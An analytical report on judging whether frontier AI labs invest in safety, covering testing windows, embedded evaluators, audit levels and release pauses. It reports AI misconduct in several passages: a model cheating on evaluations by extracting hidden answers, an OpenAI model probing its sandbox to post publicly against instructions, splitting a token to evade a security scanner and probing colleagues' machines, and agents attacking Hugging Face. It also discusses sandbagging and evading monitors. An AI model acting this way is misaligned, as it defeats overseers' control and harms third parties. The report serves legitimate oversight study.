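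In an executive order, the American government asks labs to let it examine their most capable models for "up to 30 days" before other trusted partners get them, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order Seeking Oversight of Frontier Models*. Thirty days is a maximum, so a three-day review would also comply. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft specified 90 days and that the scheme covers only models above a classified threshold. The White House finalised the details in August but had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

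The European code's figure of 20 business days is not binding, but it gives a lab that has signed the code a legal reason to allow that much time whether or not it cares about safety. Among signatories, a window of exactly that length is therefore about as likely at a complacent lab as at one that reinvests its lead (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Only the time beyond 20 days might be reinvestment.

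### Why more days may not give better tests

Extra days of testing help only if the tests can reveal the fault. Suppose a fault has a 5 per cent chance of turning up on each day of testing. Testers would have a 23 per cent chance of finding it in five days, 64 per cent in 20 and 87 per cent in 40. But if the fault appears only after the model has worked on its own for a week, and no test lasts longer than a day, testers have no chance of finding it, however many days they are given.

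Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's test suite would take a skilled person 16 hours or more. When a model can do most of the shorter tasks, its score depends heavily on those five, and rerunning them for another month would add little information. METR would need to build longer tasks, ideally before it receives the model.

Cheating was a second problem in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. Its estimate of the model's time horizon, METR's measure of task length, depended on how it scored those attempts.

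| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, relying on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. More time with the same tasks would probably have produced more disputed results.

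A lab can also have plenty of time for testing and still rely on weak evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached the top of the scale on most of the company's tests for autonomous work, so those tests could no longer show how capable the model was. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, as METR explains in its updated review.

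METR (2026), in the original version of that review, objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if all 16 people had agreed, and Anthropic had picked them at random, up to about 17 per cent of the staff could plausibly have disagreed. That minority matters because if one engineer has found a way to make the model do a researcher's job, that is better evidence of its abilities than 15 others not having found one. METR judged that the report did not support its own conclusion, but accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

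### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would in use, or may hide its abilities by deliberately underperforming, which evaluators call sandbagging. When the evaluator Apollo Research tested GPT-5.6 Sol for sandbagging, the model tried to work out what was being measured. In one test, its guesses were completely wrong in roughly 70 per cent of samples, according to Forkast, a trade news site. That is reassuring about this model, but a more capable one may guess better.

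METR also saw the model reasoning about the test environment, and OpenAI told it about incidents in which the model had concealed misbehaviour. METR found this mildly reassuring, because monitoring that catches clumsy misbehaviour would probably catch worse tendencies too. But METR would worry if the next model misbehaved much less, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection. Outside testers would need deep access to the lab's internal systems to settle that question, and more time with the model would not be enough.

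### OpenAI's long-running model

A fault that OpenAI's tests had missed appeared when its staff started using a new model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model for very long tasks. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. OpenAI let a limited group use it under monitoring.

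In one case, the model entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a better method. It had instructions to post the results only on Slack, but the contest rules called for posting on GitHub, a public site for code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access. It found one and posted its method on GitHub. Earlier models had hit the same barrier and given up.

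In another case, a security scanner stopped the model from using a login token to recover other systems' private solutions. The model split the token into two disguised pieces, rejoined them when needed, and openly described this as a way to get past the scanner.

These failures depend on persistence, so tests designed for models that work in short sessions were likely to miss them. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long sessions. It paused access, built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions better. It added a monitor that follows the whole session and can stop it, because each step may look acceptable on its own.

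OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations that had gone wrong. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and that all the misses were low-severity. It doesn't give a catch rate, and not everyone would call all of the misses minor. In one, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried and failed to get into some that belonged to other employees. Replaying known failures also can't show how well the safeguards would catch new ones.

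### Whether monitored use counts as testing

OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so labs should combine testing with limited, monitored use. METR has also relied on evidence from use. In a review of another Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) admitted that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Use produces evidence that tests don't. If monitored use counts as testing, a lab that spends three months watching 50 employees work with a new model deserves credit for those months.

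The objection is that using a model exposes people to its risks while they are still finding out how large those risks are. With Claude Opus 4.6, the public bore that risk. Keeping a model inside the lab reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. OpenAI quickly withdrew its model's GitHub post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The method in the post was harmless, but OpenAI could not have taken back a dangerous one either.

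Counting all internal use as testing would also make the window easy to inflate. Staff at a frontier lab want the best model for their own work, so a complacent lab would use a new model internally as eagerly as a careful one. If a chip shortage then delayed the public release by four months, the complacent lab could claim four months of testing.

Monitored use should therefore count only if few people have access, someone can stop a session, and access stays narrow until the lab has fixed the problems it finds. Even then, the lab should report this use separately from the time its testers had. OpenAI's account seems to meet these conditions, although outsiders have only its word for that. The account is modest evidence of reinvestment, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.5, because even a complacent lab would hesitate to keep using a model that had posted its work publicly against instructions.

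METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) recommends that outsiders periodically assess the risks from labs' internal use of AI. Each assessment would cover whatever models the lab's staff were using at the time, released or not, so a lab could not avoid scrutiny by postponing a release.

### Whether automation makes short windows harmless

A lab can defend a short testing period by arguing, with some justification, that automated tests now do in days what used to take people months. Anthropic's automated attacker, for example, outdid the company's bug bounties in a day or two. Five days of testing in 2026 may well include more attacks on a model's safeguards than five weeks did in 2023.

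But automation speeds up only part of the work. Suppose a 40-day window consists of 20 days of running tests and 20 days in which people design them, fix bugs and study the results. If automation makes the running ten times faster, the whole process takes 22 days:

new window = 20 + 20 ÷ 10 = 22

Even if the tests were instant, 20 days of work would remain. A lab that cut its window from 40 days to 22 might lose nothing, but one that cut it to five would also have to automate most of the judgment. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 depending on what counted as cheating, which shows how much can depend on that judgment. The European code also uses automated evaluations as its example of lighter tests that don't have to meet its full standards.

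The testing period is even harder to shorten when models can work on long tasks. A test in which a model works on its own for a week takes about a week, however many copies the lab runs at once. If the lab finds a fault, checking the fix takes another week.

A lab that believes its automated tests are good enough could publish the number of serious faults that those tests missed and that it found after release. The lab could keep that number low by not searching very hard after release, so an outside assessor should check how it searches.

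How a leader uses the time saved by automation also matters. If it keeps the 40-day window and runs more tests, it gives up an earlier release for the sake of safety, whereas releasing the model 18 days sooner passes the benefit to customers. Cutting the window to a few days is a worse sign, especially if the lab is comfortably ahead, its models are becoming more dangerous and it has published nothing on how well its automated tests work. A cut in those circumstances seems about three times as likely at a complacent lab as at a reinvesting one, which would lower an observer's confidence in reinvestment from 50 to 25 per cent. If a rival is about to overtake the lab, the same cut is mainly evidence of competitive pressure.

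## Access given to external evaluators

The access a lab gives external evaluators may help show whether it is careful or complacent, because a complacent lab has more to hide. Extra testing time is of little use to evaluators who can't see what they need to check.

Access has four parts: what evaluators see, who chooses and pays them, what they may publish, and whether staff may speak to them freely. A strict rule on one can cancel a generous rule on another. Suppose a careful lab has four embarrassing faults and a complacent one has 40, and each fault that becomes public costs the lab $5 million. The expected cost of letting evaluators in is

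cost = faults × share found × share published × $5 million

If the evaluators find a quarter of the faults and publish all of those, the careful lab expects to lose $5 million and the complacent lab $50 million. If a reputation for openness is worth $20 million to each lab, only the careful lab will invite the evaluators. But if both labs can block publication of all but a fifth of the findings, the expected costs fall to $1 million and $10 million, and both will invite them. The invitation then has a likelihood ratio of 1, even though the evaluators see as much as before.

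### Testers, auditors and embedded evaluators

A model tester evaluates a finished or nearly finished model, usually from its own offices. METR did this with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI let METR query the model remotely and read its raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

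Labs can train a model to do well on tests they have seen, so some evaluators keep their questions secret. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three Google DeepMind researchers as writing that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Secrecy makes the results more trustworthy, but they still concern only the model.

An auditor checks whether a company's claims are true and whether its practices meet a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the audit of a frontier lab as rigorous verification by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits.

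An embedded evaluator works inside the lab with nearly the same access as an employee, and may test models, audit practices or do both. Suppose a lab claims to monitor every AI agent its staff use. An evaluator who only tests models can't check this claim. An auditor can ask for the monitoring records and look for gaps. An embedded evaluator may also hear from an engineer that one team switched off its monitor last month because it slowed their work.

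Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a final model is not enough. Some of the worst risks arise while a lab is using a model in-house, many depend on the lab's procedures as much as on the model, and models may recognise when they are being tested. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that tests of a final model could not have caught the underlying problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator and has an interest in winning this kind of work, but its argument is sound.

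### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026, Amodei called for labs to admit embedded evaluators, and Anthropic announced its main arrangement on 15 October. According to Reuters, the company is developing three tiers of access.

| Tier | What evaluators see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (includes SecureBio) | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
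| Second | More information | Their findings without approval, minus redactions that they may dispute in public |
| Third (METR) | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as in the second tier |

Six METR staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question those redactions as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

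Reuters describes customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture as off limits to METR under the arrangement, but both UA.News and a shorter Reuters report, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, describe them as things that Anthropic can remove from publications. The difference matters most for privileged information, because a company can put its lawyers in charge of an accident inquiry, which may make the findings privileged. A complacent lab could use the exclusion to hide its worst failures if evaluators can't read such findings. Evaluators who can read the findings but not publish them can at least warn readers that something important is missing.

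SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio needs approval to publish its review, so a favourable one would be weak evidence even if SecureBio is honest. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review.

Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, will evaluate models, attack them to find weaknesses and assess whether they behave as intended. It presumably charges for this work. Accenture also has a separate partnership with Anthropic to help large companies adopt Claude, so a harsh report by Faculty could hurt its parent's sales. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that "independence and transparency are critical". Even if he means it, readers can't tell whether a gentle report reflects the evidence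 or the partnership. METR's position is better, although Anthropic still chose it. METR is a non-profit with no consulting business to protect, and it has already published a review that rejected Anthropic's reasoning about its own risks.

### Control over publication

Anthropic's terms for METR are much more generous than those it reportedly wanted ten days earlier. In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said that by 8 October Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed.

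Anthropic and OpenAI dispute parts of this description. Anthropic said it didn't fit all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over full reports and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information.

The labs have reason to be cautious because METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and an evaluator who has read one lab's training code could, deliberately or not, help a rival. The parties discussed having lab employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. These measures would protect trade secrets without giving a lab control over the conclusions, though an observer might discourage staff from talking.

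Evaluators may also censor themselves. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face attack from inside OpenAI. They changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments, though they stood by its findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They acknowledged that when they drafted and redacted the report, they took account of the risk of deterring labs from inviting evaluators after serious incidents. That worry is reasonable, since they can work only where labs let them in, but it means that evaluators with a formal right to publish may still write milder reports than they would if a regulator guaranteed their access.

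More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed an open letter in which evaluators ask for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR made its own proposal the day before Anthropic's announcement, asking for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access.

### Whether six people are enough

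"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared its arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Krell replies that those banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of procedure. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some things unreviewed. The comparison also fails because a bank doesn't choose its examiners.

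A team of six is much better placed to notice widespread neglect than a single well-hidden failure, and complacency is more likely to look like widespread neglect. Suppose METR can examine a random tenth of a lab's safety records. If one record contains evidence of a serious failure, METR has a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. If 20 records show the same kind of carelessness, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. The team can also do better than random sampling if employees tell it where to look.

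The best answer to Krell is a review by an even smaller team, one researcher each from METR and Redwood, who went to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to examine the system that monitors its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The two researchers didn't audit the whole lab in three weeks, but they found faults that its own staff had missed.

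Under the strict terms of that pilot, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers' devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions. The access improved safety but gave outsiders little evidence about the lab.

Evaluators can use AI agents to get through more material, but this makes the work less reliable. In the Hugging Face investigation, three researchers had six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their report as saying the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Krell suggests judging Anthropic by whether it adds embedded evaluators as its models become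 more capable. That is a good test, as long as the new evaluators get the same rights as the first six.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge to embed evaluators and give them employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Newsletters and the assessors' pages give most of the details.

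| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI selects the employees it may interview |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | May not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only in-house |
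| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research has the most detailed terms. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI will provide code, data, training records and intermediate versions of models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

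Apollo will publish two reports. Under terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can publish the gap if the logs show it. Without logs, Apollo has to ask OpenAI, which would then know that somebody had talked. The rule has a sensible purpose, since an engineer may be wrong and a rumour in a public report could do unfair damage. But it protects employees least when their word is the only evidence. Employees may also be cautious because OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers for sharing information with outside collaborators.

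An employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list can still contact Apollo, but Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that assessors may ask to speak to people not on the list. That helps only if the assessors already know whom to ask for, so a worried employee they have never heard of still has no private way to reach them.

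METR will study a single training run but will set its own priorities within it. OpenAI defined the run as its largest instead of picking one, which gave it less opportunity to offer METR an unusually well-behaved model. METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive". METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not yet settled its scope.

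Transluce has disclosed its terms most fully, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its six-week pilot starts in early December. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and office space. OpenAI must approve the individual staff, can redact confidential material, and decides on requests for more access. In return, Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also get the full report.

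The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction. At least one of the models Transluce will examine is internal-only, and embedded access adds most to ordinary testing when a lab hasn't released the model. If Transluce found that this model deceived its overseers while the released ones did not, it could tell the committee but not the public.

Goodfire is the hardest of the four to call an evaluator. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour, which may make the models safer. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own staff. thezvi says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. According to a press report thezvi cites, Goodfire turned down a takeover by OpenAI worth over $5 billion, so it doesn't seem eager to join the company.

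### Whether OpenAI has met Altman's pledge

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, which is strong evidence because Transluce has no reason to play down its own project. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors have very narrow scopes. She said that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. According to thezvi, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed also regard the agreements as a retreat from the pledge.

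OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the assessors get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company saying assessors can use "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and training data. This is far more access than ordinary model testers get.

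The lack of standards is a poor defence, because Altman had named a clear one, the access an employee has. Anthropic had set up a similar arrangement a month earlier, so the need for secrecy and security doesn't make one impossible. OpenAI has not yet met the pledge, but it still could, and its plan for a broader assessment by Transluce in early 2027 suggests that the first agreements may grow. Nathan Calvin, who criticised the narrowness of METR's project, also thinks the agreements are a reasonable first step.

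Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and sets different terms for each of them. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the assessors' own pages support most of the criticism. Different terms can be reasonable, since a study of training data needs different access from a study of monitoring, but they make it harder for readers to notice which questions nobody has permission to investigate.

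### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for comparing such arrangements. The levels describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, given the time and access available.

| Level | Length | Typical access | Can detect | Can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Remote access to several versions of a model and limited internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and actual practice |
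| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Training and test samples, safety documents and interviews across the company | Sloppy practices and selective reporting of results | Problems outside the sampled areas, or long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, internal communications on safety and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
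| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

The paper recommends at least AAL-1 for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced companies. It describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible. Its very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. Contributors from METR, Apollo and Transluce helped write the paper, so some of the evaluators helped design the scale that would measure their work.

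METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol was close to AAL-1. OpenAI's new agreements go further in some respects, since Transluce will see safety documents and Apollo will see training data and stay for four months. But the scopes are narrow and OpenAI controls the interviews, so the agreements can fairly be described as AAL-1 with some features of AAL-2. Even several such projects wouldn't amount to a company-wide audit. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor correctly finds that one system is well controlled but doesn't examine a riskier one elsewhere in the company. For example, METR could assess OpenAI's largest training run correctly without learning anything about the next largest.

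Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives enough access for AAL-2. METR can compare the company's documents with what its staff do, and Anthropic encourages those staff to talk. Whether the result reaches AAL-2 will depend on the work METR does with this access, because the levels describe audits. AAL-2 also requires accredited auditors, and Brundage and colleagues were still calling for someone to set up an accreditation programme. The arrangement can't reach AAL-3 under its present terms, because that level requires evaluators to have authority to examine any system and to be funded by someone other than the company.

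An AAL-2 audit may be enough to detect complacency, because a complacent lab is mostly careless and an audit at that level can find carelessness. The higher levels are for labs that deliberately deceive their auditors.

### What each term would cost a complacent lab

An audit is evidence of a lab's intentions mainly because the lab accepts exposure. Paying for the audit is almost no evidence, since the fees are trivial for a company the size of OpenAI or Anthropic.

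| Term | Cost to a complacent lab | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI's four agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access to a model | Low, because users will soon find many of its faults anyway | Yes | Yes |
| Internal documents and records | Moderate, because the lab can still steer evaluators towards its best work | Broad | Limited to agreed topics |
| Free conversation with staff | High, because staff know where the faults are | Encouraged | Restricted |
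| Publication without a veto | High if evaluators also have broad access | Yes, with redactions | Yes for Apollo and Transluce, with redactions and further limits |
| Right to reveal that the lab withheld something | Moderate, since readers may assume the worst | Yes | Yes for Apollo and Transluce |
| Evaluators whom the lab didn't choose | High, because it can't pick a gentle one | No | No |

Evaluators' right to reveal what a lab withheld deserves more attention than it gets. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do. Readers can do the same if they know about the refusal. A complacent lab might still agree to let evaluators disclose what it withheld, hoping that the disclosure will attract less attention than the withheld material would have.

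Anthropic's terms for METR combine broad access, free conversation and publication without a veto, which would be risky for a lab with many faults to hide. A likelihood ratio of about 3 in favour of reinvestment seems reasonable, and would raise an observer's confidence from 50 to 75 per cent. The ratio would be higher if Anthropic had offered these terms without public pressure, or if someone else had chosen the evaluators. OpenAI's agreements deserve a ratio of about 1.5, which would raise confidence from 50 to 60 per cent. They expose the company to some criticism it could have avoided, but a complacent lab could comfortably accept most of the restrictions, especially after a publicised accident and a voluntary accord with the White House that called for independent assessments.

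These estimates cover only the decision to grant access, and a lab can give evaluators full access and then ignore what they find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. An evaluator could publish a list of the serious faults it reported, showing when the lab fixed each one and whether the evaluator checked the fix. A complacent lab would find it hard to look good on that list without fixing the faults.

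## Release delays and training pauses

Evaluators can find a dangerous fault in a model, but only the lab can hold the model back until the fault is fixed. Holding it back directly shortens the lab's lead. Labs also delay products for reasons unrelated to safety, so an observer has to ask what the lab gave up by delaying and what else could explain the delay.

### Four ways to hold back a model

A lab postpones a release when it releases a model later than planned. It restricts a release when it gives the model, or its most dangerous abilities, only to chosen customers. It cancels a release when it decides never to release a version to the public. It pauses a training run when it stops work on an unfinished model.

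| Decision | What the lab gives up | What it keeps | Explanations other than safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postponed release | Sales until the new date, and perhaps first place | The whole model | Weak performance, or too few chips to serve customers |
| Restricted release | Sales to everyone else | Revenue and feedback from the chosen customers | Scarce chips, a government request or publicity |
| Cancelled release | The work specific to that version | The underlying model, which it can train further | Weak performance, fear of lawsuits or a better version nearly ready |
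| Paused training run | Time on later models | Its chips, which can do other work | A faulty run, a security breach or legal liability |

When compute is scarce, a lab can delay a release and lose little revenue. A lab as short of chips as Anthropic can sell everything its chips produce whether or not it releases its new model, so by withholding the model it gives up only the higher price it could have charged.

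A lab can benefit from holding back a model, because announcing that it is too dangerous to sell advertises how capable it is. A delay that comes out months later in a legal filing brings much less publicity. Outsiders can more easily rule out weak performance as the reason for a delay, since they can test the model or its successor once either is on sale.

### What a two-week pause costs

A leading model typically stays on top for seven weeks, and a two-week pause takes up about 29 per cent of that time. For a lab with a six-month lead, the same pause takes up only about 8 per cent. The pause is therefore a stronger signal from a lab with a thin lead, because that lab gives up a larger share of its lead, although a lab with a comfortable lead has more to reinvest.

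At the usual pace of progress, scores on Epoch AI's index rise about half a point in two weeks. That is close to the most a lab could lose from a two-week pause, because it assumes that all progress stops. If a lab halts one large run and its researchers use the chips for other experiments, the next model may be only a few days late.

Suppose a lab pauses for two weeks, with a 25 per cent chance that a rival will overtake it in that time, and that being overtaken would cost it $400 million. The expected cost of the pause is $100 million. If no rival releases anything, the lab was lucky, but the risk its managers accepted is still better evidence of their intentions than the outcome. If they knew that no rival had anything ready, the pause cost them very little, but they seldom know this because labs keep strong models unreleased for months.

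A rival can also gain from a pause without releasing anything during it. If it keeps training for those two weeks, its next model will be better or arrive earlier, and outsiders won't be able to trace the difference to the pause.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to handpicked technology and cybersecurity companies because it feared the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026) describes Anthropic as the first AI company to restrict a new model in this way. The restriction gave the chosen companies time to find and fix weaknesses before criminals could exploit them with a similar model.

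Anthropic made models of this class generally available in June, about nine weeks later. While Anthropic, then the leader, held back, its rival OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and led Epoch AI's public list for 47 days.

The restriction may also have cost Anthropic a lot of money. The company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $90 million a day, according to The Indian Express (2026), citing its IPO prospectus. If a general release in April would have added a tenth to revenue, nine weeks of restriction cost about $570 million. The true figure could be far lower, because Anthropic was short of chips and some of the chosen companies may have paid for access.

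Some of the restraint was probably a response to an advance in models' hacking ability across the industry. Two days after Anthropic's announcement, a source told Axios that OpenAI was finalising its own cybersecurity product for a small set of partners, which was too soon for OpenAI to have copied the idea. Politics may also have influenced how Anthropic released its models. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) described Anthropic on 22 June as "in limbo" with the American government, while OpenAI was loosening the limits on a cybersecurity model for vetted users.

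A likelihood ratio of about 2 in favour of reinvestment seems reasonable, because a complacent lab might have restricted the model for publicity but would have been less willing to keep the restriction after a rival took first place. By contrast, OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 Sol to trusted partners at the government's request, so that restriction has a ratio close to 1.

### OpenAI's August pause

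OpenAI slowed down in several steps after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

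OpenAI gave the fullest account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence that the models behaved as intended.

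OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause after it had ended. The company restarted the large run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The pause did not delay this release because the large run was for future versions of Astra. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the slowdown "impacts further-out releases", in a remark that thezvi quotes.

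OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing needed to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is trivial for OpenAI. Research did not stop, and OpenAI says in a September report by Fortune (2026) that the number of experiments per researcher in mid-August was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. Small experiments are no substitute for a large training run, but the figure suggests that much of the staff kept working at full speed.

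The monitoring that continued after the pause may matter more. OpenAI now runs automated monitors on its most capable models during any training or testing that involves tools, and on all tool use by Astra. It estimates that this adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute (the computing used to run models) that it monitors. A complacent lab would be tempted to switch the monitors off once the public lost interest.

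It is hard to tell how much the delay improved safety. In simulated tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding systems when its task was too hard, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. But OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, some of which changed the earliest stage of training, so the two-week summer delay can explain only part of the improvement. The tests were also OpenAI's own. In simulated attacks run by Britain's AI Security Institute, Astra sometimes acted outside its assigned task, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

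OpenAI may not have had a lead to reinvest. Anthropic had taken first place on Epoch AI's index in June, though by a margin so small that another edition of the index reversed the order. OpenAI may have been ahead if unreleased models count, since its president called one of them, Astra, a "generational leap".

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

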